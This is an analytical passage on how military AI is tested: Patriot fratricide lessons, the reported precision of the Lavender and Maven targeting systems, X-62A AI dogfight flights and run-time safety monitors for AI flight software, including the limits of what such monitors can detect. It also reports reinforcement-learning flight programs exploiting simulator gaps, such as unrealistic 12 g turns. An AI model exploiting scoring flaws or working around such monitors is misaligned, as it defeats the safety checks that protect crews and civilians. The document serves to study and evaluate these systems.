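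Keeping the test realistic would be difficult. After the shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". If testers plant an error every ten minutes, crews will start looking for errors. Testers would have to hide a few among many hours of routine work, which would make the test slow and expensive.

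### What changed, and what carries over to AI

After the F/A-18's loss, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission. Patriot fired no more missiles in that campaign, and no more Iraqi ballistic missiles came. The head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

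The Army later added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer than before and that similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script.

How much of this applies to systems that learn from data is debatable. Ding points out that military AI is also software, and that armed forces often hear from its users only when changing the design has become expensive. The arithmetic of rare errors and the difficulty of staying alert also don't depend on how a program acquired its rules. The comparison is weaker when it comes to fixing errors. The British board could see that Patriot's criteria were too broad and recommend narrower ones. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) warns that a similar misclassification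 may now stem from training data and a model's internal numbers, where investigators may have no single rule to correct.

Retraining such a model requires new tests of the software, and it could also make the crew's experience out of date. Hawley argues that crews must learn from practice when they can trust a system and when to look more closely. The warning signs they have learned may no longer apply after an update, so crews would need to practise with the new version, and testers would have to test crew and machine together again.

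## Accuracy claims for two targeting tools, Lavender and Maven

A Patriot crew had about a minute to judge one aircraft, but officers who use targeting software may face a list of thousands of suspected targets, so the list's accuracy matters a great deal. Israel and the United States have both used such software in war since 2023. Lavender, an Israeli system, reportedly rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. Journalists have published an accuracy figure for it and an account of how the army obtained that figure. The American Maven Smart System has a longer public history, but its supporters mostly cite figures about speed.

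### What +972 Magazine reported

*'Lavender'*, an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, appeared in +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call in April 2024. It described the Lavender system based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. All six had served in the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and had worked with AI that generated targets.

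According to these officers, Lavender drew on mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100. Its developers trained it on information about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it looked for the same characteristics in the rest of the population. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine without naming Lavender. The book's examples of suspicious characteristics include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

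About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They found that it was right about a person's affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. The army then approved general use of Lavender's lists, which had previously served only as an aid. Officers no longer had to look at the raw intelligence or ask why the software had picked someone. At its peak, the system marked about 37,000 people, most of them supposed junior militants.

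A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to confirm it was a man. The army assumed that any woman on the list was a mistake, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. B. felt he added nothing except "a stamp of approval", but he defended the method because he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

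Another officer argued that a war leaves no time to investigate every junior militant. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews take about 206 hours, or roughly one ten-hour day for a team of 20. The same team would need a month if each review took ten minutes. But checking the target's sex cannot catch the mistake that B. considered most common, in which a militant had given his phone to another man, such as a son or brother.

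### The Israeli military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected much of this in a statement to the Guardian. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described the system in question as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that attacking it would be lawful, and its procedures require a separate assessment of the military advantage and civilian harm expected from each strike. It denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

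The IDF and the officers Abraham interviewed may disagree partly because the IDF described what its directives require, while the officers described what they did. Both accounts could be accurate. Records of how long analysts spent on each target and what material they opened would largely settle whether they followed the directives.

The army's earlier statements are more consistent with Abraham's claim that the software rated people than with the denial. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a February 2023 presentation in which Unit 8200's head of data science and AI described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. According to Abraham, the officer also stressed that people make the final decisions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024)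 notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

Later work has added detail but has not settled how much the army relied on Lavender. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army used its digital tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. According to Ynetnews's summary of a Washington Post investigation, the Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the technology, most of them anonymous. They described arguments within the IDF over whether officers were scrutinising AI recommendations closely enough. Their accounts support the concern about weak review, but the 90 per cent figure still depends on Abraham's sources. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims unless the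 IDF opens its systems to them.

### What the 90 per cent figure measures

If the check took place as reported, staff sampled only people the system had already selected, so the 90 per cent figure is an estimate of the system's precision. It cannot be used to estimate how many militants the system missed.

A sample of several hundred is large enough for a fairly tight estimate. If a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen cases is correct, the 95 per cent confidence interval is approximately:

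*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If 90 per cent of 400 checked cases are correct, the square root is 0.015 and the interval runs from about 87 to 93 per cent. If testers drew many random samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true precision. For a list of 37,000 people, an interval of 87 to 93 per cent means that about 2,600 to 4,800 were wrongly marked. Checking 1,600 cases would halve the width of the interval, but it would not help if the sample was unrepresentative or the checkers used the wrong definition of a militant.

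People often read "90 per cent accurate" as a description of the software that holds wherever it is used. But precision changes, as it did for the tank detector, with the base rate, which is how common real targets are in the population that the software searches. Take an imaginary population of 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are true targets. A tool detects 90 per cent of the true targets and raises a false alarm for 1 per cent of everyone else:

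| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True targets | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Everyone else | 990 | 98,010 | 99,000 |
| Total | 1,890 | 98,110 | 100,000 |

Only 900 of the 1,890 flags are correct, a precision of about 48 per cent. Yet the tool classifies 98,910 of the 100,000 people correctly, so its developer could truthfully advertise an accuracy of 98.9 per cent. A tool that flagged nobody would have a higher accuracy, 99 per cent.

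If *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *b* the base rate, then:

precision = *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

If the same population contained 10,000 true targets, the tool would make 9,000 correct flags and 900 wrong ones. Its precision would rise to 91 per cent without any change to the software.

By the same arithmetic, if 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked, Lavender's reported figures would require a false-alarm rate of only about 0.16 per cent among residents who were not militants. At the 1 per cent rate in the table, the system would have wrongly marked more than 22,000 people. In a search of 2.3 million people, a change in the false-alarm rate that looks small in a test report can add thousands of names to the list.

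### Labels, samples and thresholds

The checkers compared Lavender's selections with their own judgement, so the result depends on how good that judgement was. They were looking for "affiliation with Hamas", which is broader than membership of its armed wing because Hamas also ran a government, with police officers and civil defence workers. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not consider militants.

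A looser definition of a correct identification can raise the measured precision considerably. Suppose the tool flags 400 people, of whom 300 belong to Hamas's armed wing and 60 are police officers or civil defence workers affiliated with Hamas. Its precision is 90 per cent if everyone affiliated counts as a correct identification, and 75 per cent if only members of the armed wing do. If the training data also includes such workers, the software learns to flag people who communicate as they do, many of whom are civilians.

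Human Rights Watch found that the tool in the 2023 presentation used "positive unlabeled learning". Developers give the algorithm a set of known militants and a much larger set of people whose status nobody has established, but no list of confirmed civilians. When the algorithm flags someone from the larger set, it may have found a new militant or made a mistake. Finding out which requires an independent check of the person, because the training data doesn't include their status.

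The known militants used to train Lavender may also have differed from the people it was used to find, which would be a form of distribution shift. B. told Abraham that before the war Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives, so the training examples may have been mostly commanders. Checking a random sample of Lavender's selections would reveal this problem as long as the checkers had good evidence about junior members. Checkers who relied on the same phone records and contacts as the software would tend to repeat its mistakes.

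The staff made their check about two weeks into the war. By April 2024, Abraham reported, the war had displaced almost the entire population. One of his sources said that in war Palestinians change phones all the time, lose contact with their families or hand a phone to someone else. A system that relies on phones could also have become less precise with each wave of displacement, even if nobody altered it.

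Officers did change the rating at which a person became a target. B. said that on days when they ran out of targets, they attacked at a lower threshold. Suppose that 10,000 people score above 80 and 9,000 of them are militants. Lowering the threshold to 70 adds 5,000 people, half of them militants. The list now has 15,000 names, of which 11,500 are correct, so precision has fallen from 90 to 77 per cent. The result of the original check would not apply to this longer list. B. also recalled that when the army defined an operative more broadly, the system began to flag civil defence workers and police officers.

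Human Rights Watch argues that nobody can scrutinise the criteria that such an algorithm develops. Even if its internal workings can't be examined, analysts can still investigate each case in a random sample of its output, as the Israeli staff reportedly did. They would need to repeat this after every change of threshold, definition or data, and report the result separately for people just above the threshold, where errors are likely to be most common. Sampling does not answer Human Rights Watch's legal objection. The laws of war presume that a person is a civilian, and a suspicion score may in practice reverse that presumption.

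### What civilian deaths say about the software

A strike on a correctly identified militant can still kill civilians. Abraham's sources said that the army preferred to bomb supposed militants at home, and that a second program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a target arrived there. Two of the sources said that in the first weeks of the war, officers were allowed to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. The IDF says that it does not assess expected civilian harm by category when it approves individual strikes.

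+972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* cites an internal Israeli intelligence database indicating that 83 per cent of Gaza's dead were civilians. That figure covers everyone killed, not only the people Lavender marked, so it does not imply that Lavender was right only 17 per cent of the time. Suppose that each strike on a home kills the marked person and five civilian relatives. If every marked person is a militant, 83 per cent of the dead are civilians. If one marked person in ten is a civilian, the figure rises only to 85 per cent. In this example, the decision to strike homes accounts for nearly all of the civilian deaths, and the software's precision hardly affects the total.

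Software may still have contributed in other ways. A longer list of targets allows more strikes, and a wrong estimate of who is in a building can make a strike look less harmful than it is. Human Rights Watch found what appeared to be operational data in the source code of an IDF evacuation website, along with population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. It could not confirm how the army used the figures. Abraham's sources said that officers sometimes bombed a house when the target was not inside, because nobody had checked in real time. A test of whether Lavender identified militants would not have covered estimates of who was in a building or checks on whether the target was there.

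### Maven's growth from image recognition to targeting

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. At first, Maven used image recognition to find and label objects in that footage. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main contractor, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

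The Maven Smart System grew out of that project and does much more. In 2024, the version used by US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Image-recognition models put yellow boxes around possible targets in live video. A user can then select a target, compare the time, distance and fuel that aircraft or other weapons would need to reach it, order the strike and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the same work used to take eight or nine separate systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

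In late 2024 Palantir added Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to the Maven Smart System. According to CSIS, language models let analysts question the system in ordinary language, search thousands of detections for patterns over time and develop possible courses of action. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense ordered that the system become a formally approved acquisition programme.

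Errors can enter at each of these stages, so a score for the yellow boxes would not measure the accuracy of the whole system. Suppose 95 per cent of the boxes mark a real military object, 98 per cent of the coordinates are correct and 97 per cent of the database entries about the site are up to date. If the errors are independent, all three are right for about 90 per cent of targets. Testers would have to measure the whole sequence, including the people who check it, to find out whether errors at one stage tend to be caught at the next.

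### Comparisons with human staff

As evidence for Maven, CSIS cites the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024, in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps tested the system. An assessment of the exercises found that a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven could match the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 people that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq campaign.

This comparison is out of date, because CSIS reports that the system has since improved dramatically, and it measures staffing rather than accuracy. The 2003 cell worked in a real war with the computers and networks of its time, so some of the reduction in staff may have come from two decades of improvements in equipment other than AI. Exercises are well suited to measuring accuracy because the organisers know what is at each location, but the passage CSIS quotes does not give the number of wrong identifications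 for either cell.

Other published comparisons also concern speed. In a book on Maven, the journalist Katrina Manson reports that an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produced the project's image-recognition models, credited them with making targeting ten times faster and language models with a further fivefold gain. CSIS argues that because people can validate the AI's labels, Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". That conclusion depends on how many errors people still catch at the higher speed, when they may not have time to check the labels, and CSIS offers no evidence on this.

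### What is public about Maven's testing

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) is one of the best public sources on how the Pentagon judged Maven's image recognition. Officials at the NGA told GAO that the Pentagon first funded the project without well-defined or documented requirements because it wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible. The officials later found that they could not hold companies accountable for their weekly deliveries, and are now adding metrics and requirements for model performance before awarding follow-on contracts.

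Without a requirement, testers can measure how well software performs but cannot say whether it passed. A model that finds 80 per cent of the vehicles in a set of drone pictures may help an analyst with a backlog of video but may be useless to an officer who needs to know whether a road is clear. The missing requirements are also consistent with the National Academies' finding that the Air Force added such tools to intelligence systems outside the normal acquisition process.

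Maven's managers tested products from several companies under fairly small contracts before committing to larger purchases, and they put test and evaluation officials on the teams that advise on decisions. This is a sensible way to choose between suppliers, but GAO does not report the scores, the test conditions or the rate of false identifications. Its account also covers only the image-recognition work, not the complete system that commanders use. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment when reporters asked about Maven's performance in the war with Iran (Al-Monitor, 2026).

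### The 2026 campaign against Iran

The United States began its air and missile campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. It struck 1,000 targets on the first day and more than 13,000 by 9 April, according to Central Command figures reported by Vision of Humanity. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Al-Monitor reports that after three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day.

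It is hard to say how much of this pace was due to Maven. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system existed. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, say the tempo was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The two comparisons evidently use different baselines, and neither separates the effect of the software from that of prewar planning or the number of aircraft and missiles available. Kane and Chaudhry also cite Manson's book for a rate of 5,000 targets a day. The campaign's totals imply a far lower sustained rate of strikes, so the figure is better read as a claim about how fast the system can process targets.

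Accounts of the language model's part also differ. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Decoder, summarising the Washington Post, reports that the combined system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. If it suggested hundreds and the armed forces struck 1,000, many of the targets may have come from elsewhere. The Decoder also reports, citing the Guardian, that Palantir's system recommends weapons and uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. These accounts do not establish which tasks Claude performed and which older image-recognition or database software performed. The Pentagon kept using Claude during a contract dispute with Anthropic, which suggests that it found the model useful but does not show how often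 the model was wrong.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools helped his staff sift through vast amounts of data in seconds. That speed can leave people more time to judge each target, or it can produce more targets for the same people to judge. Ten analysts each working ten hours a day can spend an hour on each target if there are 100, but only six minutes if the software supplies 1,000. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, warned that approval could become "a mere formality". The officers who spoke to Abraham had described that as their daily routine in Gaza.

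Small error rates also matter more at this scale. If testers check 100 of the system's targets and find 99 correct, the 95 per cent interval for its precision runs from about 95 to almost 100 per cent. Over 13,000 targets, that range corresponds to anywhere from almost no wrong targets to about 700.

### The school at Minab

The strike on the girls' school in Minab came on the first day of the campaign, and Klare puts the number of dead at more than 170. According to a preliminary Central Command assessment he cites, American intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long since become a school. He also writes that the site had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.

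Other evidence in the same article makes it hard to blame the software with confidence. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, and they attributed it to human error. Klare calls the role of AI unclear. The outdated map is the best-supported part of the explanation. It is not known whether Maven proposed the school, ranked it above other sites or only displayed it, or what the reviewing officers saw.

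Human error and software could both have contributed. Someone failed to update the map, and a program that used it could have carried the mistake into a target list within seconds. Staff working on paper from the same map could have made the same mistake.

A better image-recognition score might have made no difference, because a model can correctly identify a building without detecting that it is now a school. A more useful test would load a training copy of the system with outdated entries for several hundred sites whose use has changed, such as barracks that have become schools or clinics. Testers would count how many of these entries the software marked as doubtful and how many the reviewers caught while working at wartime speed. Even if only one entry in 500 were out of date, a campaign against 13,000 targets would include about 26 such entries, and reviewers who could consult only the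 same outdated map would have little chance of finding any.

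## Trials of autonomous aircraft and boats

The Pentagon has published little about how it tested Maven, but much more about flying a fighter jet with machine-learned software. The jet is the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School in California uses to try out flight controls. DARPA and the Air Force first flew it with AI in December 2022, under the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme. They chose dogfighting, or close-range combat between aircraft, as the test problem because it is fast, dangerous and hard to master.

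### From the simulator to the cockpit

The ACE developers trained their flight programs by reinforcement learning. A program flies a simulated aircraft, an algorithm scores the result, and many small adjustments make high-scoring manoeuvres more likely. Shield AI, one of the developers, ran millions of simulated dogfights a day and matched its best programs against increasingly strong opponents, according to its *Autonomy for the World*. In August 2020, the winning program in a DARPA contest beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five of their simulated fights.

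That program had not yet learned the rules that keep pilots safe, The Washington Times (2024) reported. The simulations also left out the aircraft's structural limits, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Reinforcement learning favours any manoeuvre that raises the score, so if a simulated F-16 can turn at 12 g without damage, the program may learn to win that way. The developers added structural limits before the first real flights.

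Shield AI then tested its programs in three stages: in a detailed simulation, connected to real aircraft hardware, and in supervised flight. It expected a program to shoot down its opponent in more than 90 per cent of fights when attacking, and to lose fewer than 10 per cent of fights when defending. The flight rules required the jet to stay above 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet from any other aircraft. Johns Hopkins APL, a university laboratory, built the software that connected the programs to the jet. It put the training rules and safety protocols into that software and monitored them there before flight.

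The X-62A made its first 12 flights for ACE and a related Air Force project between 1 and 16 December 2022, against simulated opponents. Engineers could switch programs in minutes and fly an updated version within hours, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. They loaded the programs from laptops beside the aircraft, or sometimes after take-off. A safety pilot was on board to take control if anything went wrong.

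ACE made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024), and its engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software in that time. In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. It defended first, then attacked, and finally met the other jet nose to nose. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, a distance they would cover in just over a second if that was their closing speed.

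### What the safety record covers

The safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights, according to Kohler. Colonel James Valpiani, who led the Test Pilot School, told The Debrief that there were "no violations of the training rules" by the programs. This is a good result, given that dogfighting has caused dozens of mid-air collisions between human pilots.

Twenty-one flights is also a small sample. A program that broke a rule on one flight in ten would still have an 11 per cent chance of completing all 21 without a violation (0.9²¹). This calculation assumes that the same program flew every time, but several developers supplied programs, and engineers changed nearly 5,000 lines of software per flight on average.

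According to The Air Current, the aircraft also had a system of "safety trips", proven in the late 1990s, that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft gets close to one, the system disconnects the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said this made every test no riskier than normal F-16 flying. A program could cause many trips without breaking a training rule or making a pilot use the switch, so testers would learn more about the software from a count of trips than from a count of violations.

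According to Josh Wallin, test pilots in the programme often switched the software off. But Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE for DARPA, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that pilots never had to take control from the AI, even in the flights before the dogfights. Perhaps pilots ended some runs early by choice, and Hefron did not count those. A log of every disengagement and its cause would show whether this explains the difference.

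Hefron declined to say who won the dogfights, because the results are classified. He told Breaking Defense (2024) that the question did not capture what the team had tested. That is reasonable for a safety trial, but outsiders have evidence only that the AI could fly a dogfight within the rules, not of how well it fought.

ACE also used sensors in jet trainers to record test pilots' physical responses, which gave researchers clues about whether the pilots trusted the AI to fly while they managed the wider battle. These recordings could help detect automation bias before a system reaches a squadron, though a pilot may be calm either because the software is good or because he has stopped checking it.

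### Where simulation and flight differ

Hefron reported no major problems in the first flights but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). A simulator might, for instance, make the controls respond a fraction of a second too soon, and a program that practised in it millions of times would learn timing that is wrong for the real aircraft.

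Only the people in the cockpit noticed some of the differences. Pilots told Shield AI that its program closed in too aggressively for a gun shot, and suggested limiting its closing speed according to its distance from the other aircraft. Engineers added the limit to the training, and the company says precision and safety improved in the next tests. Shield AI made such corrections between flights rather than waiting for a formal test event.

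A later project, Have Remy, tried to make the programs less dependent on any one simulator. Students at the Test Pilot School and engineers from Lockheed Martin trained programs to dodge missiles in simulations whose conditions varied at random. If the simulated aircraft is sometimes heavier or slower to respond, a program has to learn manoeuvres that work across a range of conditions, ideally including those of the real aircraft. The team chose at least five of the dozens of programs for about half a dozen flights in the autumn of 2025, according to Aerospace America.

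Most of the manoeuvres matched expectations. Once, however, when the aircraft needed to turn left, the program banked right and pushed instead of banking left and pulling, which left the crew floating out of their seats. That manoeuvre is not necessarily wrong for an uncrewed aircraft, but a human wingman would have trouble predicting it. The participants said they aimed to see whether skills carried over from simulation to flight, not whether the AI evaded every missile, since some were impossible to evade.

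The X-62A also began with an easier problem than a combat aircraft would face. As of 2025, it had no real-world sensors and did not fly in contested environments or against uncooperative opponents, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In April 2026, an AI program used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept another aircraft (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*). In *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), Lockheed Martin, which makes the sensor, reported 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights. The success rate depends on how many intercepts were attempted. If there were 27 attempts and all succeeded, the true success rate is very probably at least 89 per cent, but 27 successes in 40 attempts would be a rate of only 68 per cent.

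AI has since flown a standard F-16 whose pilot can switch between human and AI control. When DARPA (2026) announced the flights, it quoted Valpiani, by then a brigadier general, as saying that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it in the confusion of war.

### How a run-time monitor works

The X-62A's safety trips are an example of a run-time monitor, a simple program that checks a complex one as it runs and takes over at a set boundary. Engineers can thoroughly verify the simple program but not the complex one.

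Take an altitude floor of 10,000 feet. The monitor needs a backup manoeuvre, which here is to level the wings and pull up at 4 g until the aircraft stops descending. It then works through these steps many times a second:

1. It reads the aircraft's height, speed and dive angle.
2. It calculates the lowest point the aircraft would reach if the backup manoeuvre began now.
3. If that point is safely above 10,000 feet, it passes the AI's commands to the controls unchanged.
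4. If not, it disconnects the AI and flies the backup manoeuvre.
5. When the aircraft is level, it gives control to the safety pilot.

The calculation in step 2 can be short. For an aircraft with its wings already level and a constant speed *V*, dive angle *γ* and pull of *n* g, the height lost is:

*Vt* sin *γ* + (*V*²/*g*) × ln[(*n* − cos *γ*)/(*n* − 1)]

The first part is the fall during the delay *t* before the aircraft responds, and the second is the fall during the pull-up (*g* is the acceleration due to gravity). At 800 feet per second, with a one-second delay, the results are:

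| Dive angle | Height lost in the delay | Height lost in the pull-up | Lowest height at which to take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 140 ft | 100 ft | 10,240 ft |
| 30° | 400 ft | 870 ft | 11,270 ft |
| 60° | 690 ft | 3,060 ft | 13,760 ft |

A monitor that always took over at 11,000 feet would interrupt harmless shallow dives and act far too late in steep ones. In practice, engineers would also add a margin for wind and instrument errors.

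The monitor does not need to identify the reason for the AI's dive. Engineers only have to check one manoeuvre across a range of speeds and angles, instead of every decision the AI might make. They can also replace the AI without verifying the monitor again. An official on the Air Force project that shared the December 2022 flights said the safety trips made it possible to fly, update and refly programs within hours.

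An abrupt takeover can be disconcerting, and it ends the task. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that takes control gradually by blending the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre. The backup's share is *e*^(−*βh*), where *h* is the smallest safety margin the aircraft would have during the backup manoeuvre and *β* is a constant that sets how sharply the monitor reacts. The share rises from nearly zero far from the limit to one at the limit.

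Tests of this monitor on the X-62A in September 2024 covered five flights and 14 test points. Pilots tried to break the monitor's limits, which included an altitude floor of 18,700 feet. The aircraft stayed above the floor, though it bounced gently when a pilot kept pushing towards it. The force on the aircraft exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the real controls behaved less simply than in the mathematical model. The model treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind, and the mathematical guarantee of safety applies only as far as the model is accurate.

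A human pilot flew in all of these tests, so they show that the monitor can restrain a reckless pilot but not how it would interact with an AI, which might issue much faster or stranger commands. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a related monitor kept a neural network within its limits, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

A monitor can only enforce limits it can measure. If the altimeter reads 2,000 feet too high, the monitor will act too late. It may also have no safe option when another aircraft is directly above and the altitude floor is directly below. Most important for a weapon, it cannot detect that the AI has chosen the wrong target. An aircraft could fire at an airliner from 20,000 feet, in level flight and inside its permitted airspace, without crossing any of these limits.

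Engineers could enforce some limits on weapons with a simple program that checks that a target's coordinates lie inside an approved area or that a person has authorised the shot. To check that a vehicle is a tank and not a lorry, the program would need recognition software as complex as the software it was supervising. In an assurance case, a monitor can therefore support the claim that an aircraft will stay above 10,000 feet, but a claim about whom the aircraft will attack needs separate evidence from tests of the recognition software and the people who use it.

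### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets that will carry missiles and fly alongside crewed fighters. General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance first flew in August 2025. Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury followed in October, and the company emphasised that it flew semi-autonomously from the start (Losey, 2025, *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests*).

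In June 2026 the Air Force gave both companies development and production contracts, according to Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026), although neither aircraft had yet fired a missile. The Fury did so in July, in a long-range strike on a simulated target, and the Vengeance launched an air-to-air missile at a digital target in November. These launches tested whether the aircraft could carry and fire a weapon. Because the targets were simulated, they could not test whether the aircraft's sensors would have found a real opponent or whether the missile would have hit one.

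Less information about the autonomy software is public. In October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave a Fury high-level instructions, which its software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks, according to *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026). The Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres or the software, according to *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026). Later that month, several of the uncrewed jets flew in formation and practised air combat using Shield AI's Hivemind software. The company did not say how many aircraft took part or which models, according to *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time* (UA.News).

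All of these reports describe things the aircraft did at least once. A commander would need to know how often the software followed an instruction correctly, how often someone intervened and what happened when the radio link failed. The Air Force may well have these figures, since it plans to use data from the F-22 flight in developmental testing. It wants 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032, in a fleet of 1,000.

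Shield AI expects that the Air Force will eventually fly a mission, update the software overnight and fly again the next day. The X-62A shows that this is feasible in a test programme, with a person aboard to take control when the monitor disconnects the AI. An uncrewed jet's monitor must instead put the aircraft into a state that is safe without a pilot, such as circling in empty airspace or flying home. Testers would have to show that it can still do so when the aircraft is damaged or its navigation signal is jammed.

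### The failed trials of 2025

A Navy test off California in July 2025 showed that stopping is not always a safe state for a drone boat. One boat stalled unexpectedly, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, a second drone boat hit it, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. Rival companies Saronic and BlackSea Technologies had built the boats. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and reported that in another Navy test weeks earlier, the captain of a support boat had been thrown into the water.

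The Wall Street Journal reported in November on drone boats that relied on Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. After one exercise, personnel worked overnight and into the morning to tow the boats to shore. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of safety violations and said company representatives had misguided the military. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes their warning of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and checked the software's configuration immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

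During Air Force tests in Florida, one of Anduril's Altius drones fell 8,000 feet to the ground after release and another spiralled to earth, according to OODA Loop's *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. Earlier, in January 2025, one of the company's Ghost X helicopters crashed during Army training in Germany, according to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*.

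The military and its contractors chose what to publish about the X-62A, whereas much of the evidence about the boats and drones comes from videos and internal documents that reporters obtained. These incidents therefore do not prove that the Air Force tests its software better than the Navy does. A comparable leak from the X-62A programme might include embarrassing cases in which its safety system tripped. However, the X-62A's developers could test software with less risk that an error would cause a crash, because the monitor and safety pilot could intervene. The sailors' warning suggests that people near the boats had less protection.

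### Telling a useful failure from a bad product

Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, replied that the Journal had presented the normal setbacks of developing hardware as dysfunction. According to TBPN Digest's *Anduril pushes back on WSJ 'we fail a lot' hit piece* (2025), he ridiculed the newspaper for citing a fire that covered 0.0002 per cent of a test site. He said that Camp Pendleton, a Marine Corps base, has more than 200 fires a year with mature weapons.

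Luckey is right that a trial which never finds a fault is probably too easy. Shield AI's overaggressive gun attacks were a useful fault, since pilots noticed them, engineers corrected them and the correction was checked on the next flights. But his point about fires does not address the sailors' complaints about danger to people and bad guidance from the manufacturer. The collision off California happened in a test meant to showcase the boats, where a fault is more worrying than in an early engineering trial because the developers should already have looked for it.

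An outsider could judge such failures much better with a few pieces of information:

- **The purpose of the trial and its pass mark, both written down beforehand.** Otherwise a company can describe any failed demonstration as an experiment.
- **The number of runs or operating hours.** Two crashes in two launches would suggest a serious defect, whereas two in 200 might be acceptable for a cheap drone.
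- **The cause and the correction.** The record should show which software version failed, what engineers changed and whether the same fault came back.
- **The danger to people.** An empty boat that sinks inside a cleared area is a loss of equipment, but a boat that drags down a crewed vessel is a failure of the test plan as well.

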